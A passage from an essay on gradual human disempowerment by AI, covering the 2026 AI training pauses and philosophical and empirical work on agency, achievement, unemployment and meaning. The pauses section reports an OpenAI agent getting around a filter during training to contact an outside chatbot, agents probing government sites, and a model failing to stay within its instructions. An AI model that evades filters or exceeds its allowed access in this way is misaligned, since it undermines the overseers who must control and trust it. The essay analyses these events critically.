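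In the benefits office, by contrast, the system does exactly what its owners ask. No alarm sounds, and nobody wants to switch the system off because people would not get their money. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that "corrigibility" would solve gradual disempowerment. The word usually means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, though the commenter uses it in a particular sense. An AI system that actively helped people to understand and overrule it might well slow the loss of skill. An off switch alone would not slow that loss, since people also have to know when to use it and be able to manage without the system.

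The two dangers can make each other worse. An organisation whose staff can no longer check an AI system will be slow to notice if the system starts pursuing aims of its own. The more the organisation depends on the system, the longer its managers will hesitate to shut it down on suspicion.

### The pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their AI training, which strong determinists would not expect. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities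 and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI agent got around a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

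So people can still stop the training of an advanced AI system, even when stopping is expensive. But Barnett and his colleagues never denied that people could cause delays, and a few weeks is a short delay. Every pause came after something had gone wrong, so the pauses are better evidence that companies can react than that anyone is choosing where the technology should go.

The pauses were also decisions by a few executives. Voters did not order them and could not have stopped training from resuming. If most people had wanted a longer pause, there is little sign that they would have got one. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that the American president opposed slowing down. At the end of the month he and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary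 and unenforceable in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026).

The executives have said that competition limits what they can do. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to accept evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his company had delayed a model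 over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

Amodei was asking for the kind of coordination that is one of Assadi's three conditions, and so far it exists mostly as promises. A stronger test would be companies keeping to a pause for a year while losing customers to a competitor that had refused to join, or a law that made them all stop at once.

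Pausing will also become more disruptive. When OpenAI stopped its training runs, people still did most of the research and could continue other work, and most of its customers could keep using older models. A company that had handed most of its research to AI would have to stop much of that research too. It might also have few people left who could judge whether it was safe to resume.

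## Can a person who is not needed still lead a life of his or her own?

Suppose that voters kept control of the machines and used it to give everyone a comfortable income. A woman in that country could vote, travel and live where she liked. She might still find that little of what she did mattered, because a machine would have done it better. Put as an argument, the worry looks like this:

1. People have agency over their lives only if what they do makes a difference to something they care about.
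2. An act makes a difference only if things go better than they would have gone without it.
3. If a machine would otherwise do the same thing at least as well, things would go no worse without the person.
4. So once machines do everything at least as well as people, people lose most of their agency, however much money they have.

The argument is strongest for someone like a volunteer medic. Suppose she treats 100 people whose hearts have stopped and saves 20 who would have died without help, but a machine would have saved 30. If a machine always arrives when she does, ten more of every 100 patients will die when she insists on treating them herself, so a good medic would step back.

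But if the nearest machine is so far away that it would save nobody, she saves 20 lives. The third premise is about what a machine would do, which can be much less than what it could do. So people would keep more chances to help if machines were few or their owners didn't share them. A society that provided better for everyone would leave fewer emergencies to volunteers.

If the machine were only as good as the medic, and stood by while she treated a patient, he would have lived either way. Most people would still say that she saved him, as they do now when a second medic is standing nearby. The second premise is too strict here, because people can bring about a result that would have happened anyway. But this doesn't help a medic who is worse than the machine, because treating the patient herself would give him a worse chance of survival.

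An amateur violinist who plays quartets with friends is in a different position, because she wants to play, and a machine can't do that for her. This is still true after more than a century of recordings that sound better than she does. Machines did take away another aim from people like her, which was to provide music for others who needed it. Before the gramophone, a family that wanted music after dinner needed somebody who could play.

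Parents have both kinds of aim. A father wants his daughter to eat well, learn fractions and sleep soundly, and a machine might see to all of that better than he does. He also wants to be the one who brings her up. No machine can be her father, but if she takes her homework, nightmares and quarrels to a machine, he will have much less to do with her. He could reasonably decide to explain fractions himself, a little worse, because the time together matters more than the better explanation. But he would be wrong to handle a fever himself if only the machine could diagnose it.

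The argument therefore applies to aims that concern a result, such as a patient's survival, but not to aims that include the person's own participation. Agency would shrink but not disappear, and people who wanted to be useful to strangers would lose the most.

### Deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He distinguishes two stages: shallow redundancy, in which machines have taken over the jobs, and deep redundancy, in which they have also made people's private efforts unnecessary. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) cites Bostrom's examples of tiny robots that keep people's bodies fit while they sleep and brain editing that gives them new skills without study.

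Deep redundancy would affect even the violinist. She practises scales because there is no other way to learn to play well. If she could acquire the skill overnight, she would need another reason to practise, such as enjoying it or wanting to have earned the skill.

Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a leisure culture and educating people for hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. For deep redundancy, he suggests that life might be so full of pleasure and beauty that a shortage of meaning would matter less. AI could also design challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also questions the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life has to produce something good, and asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things that exist. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up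 for how much lost meaning.

Appreciating the world may give a life meaning, but it need not involve agency, because a person could do it all day without deciding anything. Artificial purpose involves more agency. A mountaineer who climbs to a summit she could reach by helicopter still chooses a route, takes risks and succeeds or fails. But she also chose to climb. If an AI system picked her challenges for her, she would have less say over her own aims.

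Chace, another reviewer, doubts that a solved world is possible, since solving one problem has always revealed several more. This is a good reason to expect endless work, but not to expect that people would do it if machines were better at the new problems too.

### Achievement and shame

Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player. Danaher and Nyholm begin with his case in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020) and ask what automation does to achievement at work.

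They judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in causing it, the effort or training it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation can reduce all but the last. A mechanic who services the robots in a car factory contributes to the cars only indirectly. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has no chance to plan ahead. Supervisors keep more of the creative work, but few such jobs exist, and even AlphaGo's designers did not choose its moves.

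Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that automation may well remove some achievements but could also make new ones possible, so there need not be fewer overall. Evidence from the game of Go offers some support for this. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that human play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared.

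Lee had wanted to be the best, and AlphaGo made that impossible for any human. Most Go players never had a chance of being the best, so they didn't lose one. Danaher and Nyholm themselves count Lee's titles as achievements because of the excellence he showed, although who won made no difference to the world. On that view, games could still provide achievements after general obsolescence. Achievements whose value lies in benefiting other people, like a new vaccine, would be harder to find.

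In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders described a feeling close to Lee's, which he called Promethean shame. Grigenti's *Günther Anders* explains it as people's shame at the high quality of the things they have made. People should be proud of these things, but Anders thought they mostly meet them as goods they can or can't afford, as Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) recounts. A washing machine reminds its buyer of what he lacks, and he doesn't feel that he helped to create it. Anders thought people were even ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured, and that the shame was sharpest when they first saw a "thinking machine". Political Theology's *on the soul and its discontents* compares such people to the worker in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, who can't keep up with the assembly line and falls into the machine.

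Anders described a mood but didn't measure how many people shared it. Few people feel ashamed that a crane can lift more than they can. Shame seems more likely when people's self-image depends on a skill that a machine does better, as Lee's did, and it could become common if machines outdid people at reasoning and conversation.

### Becoming a recipient

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher has a broader fear, that automation will make adults live more like moral patients, receiving good things without doing much to bring them about. A moral patient is a being that others can benefit or harm, while a moral agent can take responsibility for its actions. Adults are both, but babies are only patients. Danaher expects adults to keep the capacity to act but to have less need and less desire to use it.

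Losing one outlet for agency needn't matter, since a commuter who no longer drives can do something else with her time. Danaher's argument depends on several outlets closing together. Machines would take people's jobs. In government, officials would become like the staff of the benefits office, approving whatever the software recommended. In private life, people would let software choose their partners, exercise and meals. He calls a basic income, a regular payment to everybody, partly "agency-denying" because people would receive money instead of earning it by producing something of value.

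He admits that having to earn a living can also restrict agency. A cook with a guaranteed income can leave an employer who bullies her and decide for herself what to do next. Whether the money makes her a mere recipient depends on what she can do with it and whether somebody can take it away if she causes trouble.

The claim about private life is the weakest part of the argument, because people can refuse to let an app plan their weekend, whereas a clerk can't stop her employer from replacing her. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, points out that Danaher needs to support his assumption that most people will give in to relying too much on machines. Some people may give in and others may not, as with television. Danaher also assumes that AI will be friendly, or at least neutral.

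### Useless and superfluous

Hannah Arendt, who compared stateless people with slaves, used a harsher word than "recipient". In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she described the stateless people of Europe between the wars and the prisoners in Nazi and Soviet camps as people who had become "superfluous".

Arendt thought stateless people had lost something more basic than any particular right, "a place in the world which makes opinions significant and actions effective" (quoted by the blog emptywheel). Unless they committed a crime, nothing they did affected how others treated them.

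Totalitarian rulers, Arendt wrote, wanted "a system in which men are superfluous". By her account, they first arrested people who had done nothing and put them in camps, so that innocence protected nobody. They then forced prisoners to take part in crimes against each other, so that conscience could no longer guide them. Last, they attacked prisoners' individuality, and with it their power to begin something new. Prisoners often worked without producing anything, because the purpose was to dominate them.

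Obsolescence in the economists' sense takes away a reason for others to pay someone, but it leaves in place the institutions that oblige others to listen. A typist replaced by a machine can still join a party, complain to a newspaper and sue her employer in a court that has to hear her. Qatar's foreign workers are in the opposite position, since the country depends on their work but gives them no vote. People have to impose this kind of political exclusion on each other deliberately.

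Arendt thought totalitarian ideas reflected many people's experience of being superfluous "on an overcrowded earth", and mass unemployment was part of that experience. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she warned that automation might produce "a society of laborers without labor". She feared this because modern people had come to see almost everything they did as a way of making a living, so they would not know what to do with their freedom.

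### What happens to people who lose their work

The best-known study of people whose work was no longer needed took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed by early 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel took a team there in the winter of 1931–32 and published *Marienthal* in 1933. Nobody had a job in about three-quarters of the 478 families. The team kept a file on every family, asked people to write down how they spent the day, and recorded how fast they walked down the main street.

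The villagers did less with their free time than before. They borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although borrowing had become free. Men drifted through the day and had trouble saying how they had filled it. Women were busier, because they had to run a household on very little money, but many said they would rather be back at the mill.

Poverty explains much of this. Average monthly income per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, was 34 schillings in the families the team called unbroken, 30 in the resigned, 25 in the despairing and 19 in the apathetic. The authorities also stopped the benefits of people they caught doing odd jobs, so the villagers had little freedom to make themselves useful.

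Losing a job can even shorten people's lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s with death records up to 2006. They studied men who had been with the same employer for years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs, where employers are less likely to single out the sick. In the year after the layoff, these men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who had not been laid off. Twenty years later, their risk was still 10% to 15% higher.

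The men whose earnings fell most also had the largest increases in mortality, and Americans often lose health insurance with their jobs. But money is probably not the whole explanation. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie, in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), followed Swedes whose workplaces closed in 1987 or 1988, when unemployment insurance replaced up to 90% of lost pay and health care did not depend on having a job. Men's mortality still rose by 44% over the first four years, though women's overall mortality didn't.

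Lottery winners are a useful comparison because they gain money without becoming less needed. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) found that Swedish winners cut back their work only modestly, earning about $1,100 less a year for each $100,000 they won. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, though the effects on their happiness and mental health were smaller and less certain. So unearned income doesn't seem to demoralise people who can still work if they like.

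### Money, standing and being needed

Someone who is laid off usually loses income, standing and the sense of being needed at once. Two further studies help separate these losses.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people into retirement. Unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work. Life satisfaction changed little on average for people who retired from a job.

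Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some a weekly payment, paid others about the same amount to do simple survey work, and compared both with a third group. The work improved people's mental wellbeing, but the payment alone did not. When asked, 66% of the workers said they were willing to continue for a while without pay.

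| Group | Income | Standing | Does an employer need them? | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed Germans who retire | Similar | Higher | No, as before | Much better |
| Employed Germans who retire | Usually lower | Similar | No longer | Similar |
| Refugees who receive cash | Higher | Similar | No, as before | Similar |
| Refugees who receive paid work | Higher | Probably higher | Yes | Better |

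The first row suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. A man of 60 who goes from jobseeker to pensioner still has no job, but nobody thinks he ought to be at work. The second row suggests that people can stop being needed by an employer without much harm if they keep their standing. The refugee experiment shows that work can give people something that money doesn't, but the work gave them routine and company as well as purpose, so the experiment can't isolate the value of being needed.

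All of these people lived in societies where others worked. If nobody had a job, there would be no employed neighbours to be ashamed in front of. Andrew Clark, in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when more of the people around them were unemployed too. Marienthal is a reason not to rely on this too much, since most families there were out of work and many gave up anyway, though they were also poor and had known a better life.

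The experience of retirees may make not being needed look easier than it would be in the future. A retired bus driver can tell herself that she has done her share, and her daughter may need her to collect the children from school. A 25-year-old who had never been needed would have no career to look back on, and if a machine collected the children, perhaps nobody would ask for that help either. The evidence gives some grounds for thinking that people could bear general obsolescence if they had money and respect, but it can't show where the respect would come from.

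### Would relationships be enough?

Many people expect status to come from friends and family. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier thinks they may be right and is not pleased about it. She looks at three groups for whom work was not a source of status.

At Versailles, the courtiers of Louis XIV had every comfort and spent their days on intrigue. One, the duc de Saint-Simon, filled his memoirs with disputes about rank, such as whether magistrates could wear certain hats in front of dukes. In the 1980s, the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in an American city who had never expected to need jobs. They raised funds for hospitals and orchestras, and about a third disliked doing it. One spoke of the satisfying "illusion of being useful". In the 1950s, the Italian Americans of Boston's West End worked only as much as they had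 to and lived for their circle of relatives and friends. They enjoyed each other's company but bullied boys who did too well at school. When the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood, they failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

Collier concludes that people don't need work to find meaning, but they do need respect. A job lets them earn respect for what they do, from people who needn't like them or know their parents. Where respect depends on belonging to a group, people guard the group's borders and punish members who are different. She also draws on Adam Smith, who thought that friendship became freer in commercial societies because people no longer needed friends to survive.

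Her examples don't quite isolate the effect of living without work. The courtiers competed because the king handed out land and offices, and Ostrander's women depended on their husbands' money. A legally guaranteed income for everyone would remove that kind of dependence, and so meet Smith's condition without jobs. The West Enders had jobs, but bad ones that brought them little respect. Collier's point about respect still holds, because a guaranteed income can't make anybody admire the person who receives it.

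People who are not needed can still lead lives of their own in choirs, chess clubs and sports leagues, where they are judged by what they do and nobody has to pay them. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds volunteer fire departments and amateur orchestras, but argues that people probably won't join such groups just because they have the time. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it. The share who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022. The essay argues that people have to learn such interests young. Its author has a stake in that conclusion, because he runs an institute that teaches through philosophical discussion. Figures from people with jobs can't show what they would do if they lost those jobs, although unemployed people in Marienthal also left library books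 unread, which suggests that free time alone is not enough.

Caring for each other probably cannot occupy everyone either, according to the essay. Good care is demanding, and people who do it only because they have nothing else to do may come to resent it. The person receiving care might also prefer a machine. In some studies, people have rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than humans' replies.

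### What would be new

Aristocrats have long lived without being economically useful, and millions of pensioners do so now. Many of them lead lives of their own. The unemployed have often found this much harder, mostly because they lacked money and respect. Machines have also outdone people before at things they love.

But nearly all of these people could find someone who needed them if they looked. A bored aristocrat could take up medicine, a lottery winner could go back to work, and a pensioner could help at a food bank that is short of volunteers. If machines did everything better and were available to everyone, the food bank would never be short of help. People could still play, love their families, argue about politics and set themselves difficult tasks. But they could no longer decide to make themselves useful to a stranger, unless the stranger specifically wanted a human being.

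Children would grow up never having been needed. They might not miss it, just as few people now miss having to find their own food. Or they might find it hard to take their own aims seriously if nobody had ever relied on them for anything. No society has brought up a generation this way, and studies of adults who lost a job or retired can't show which would happen.
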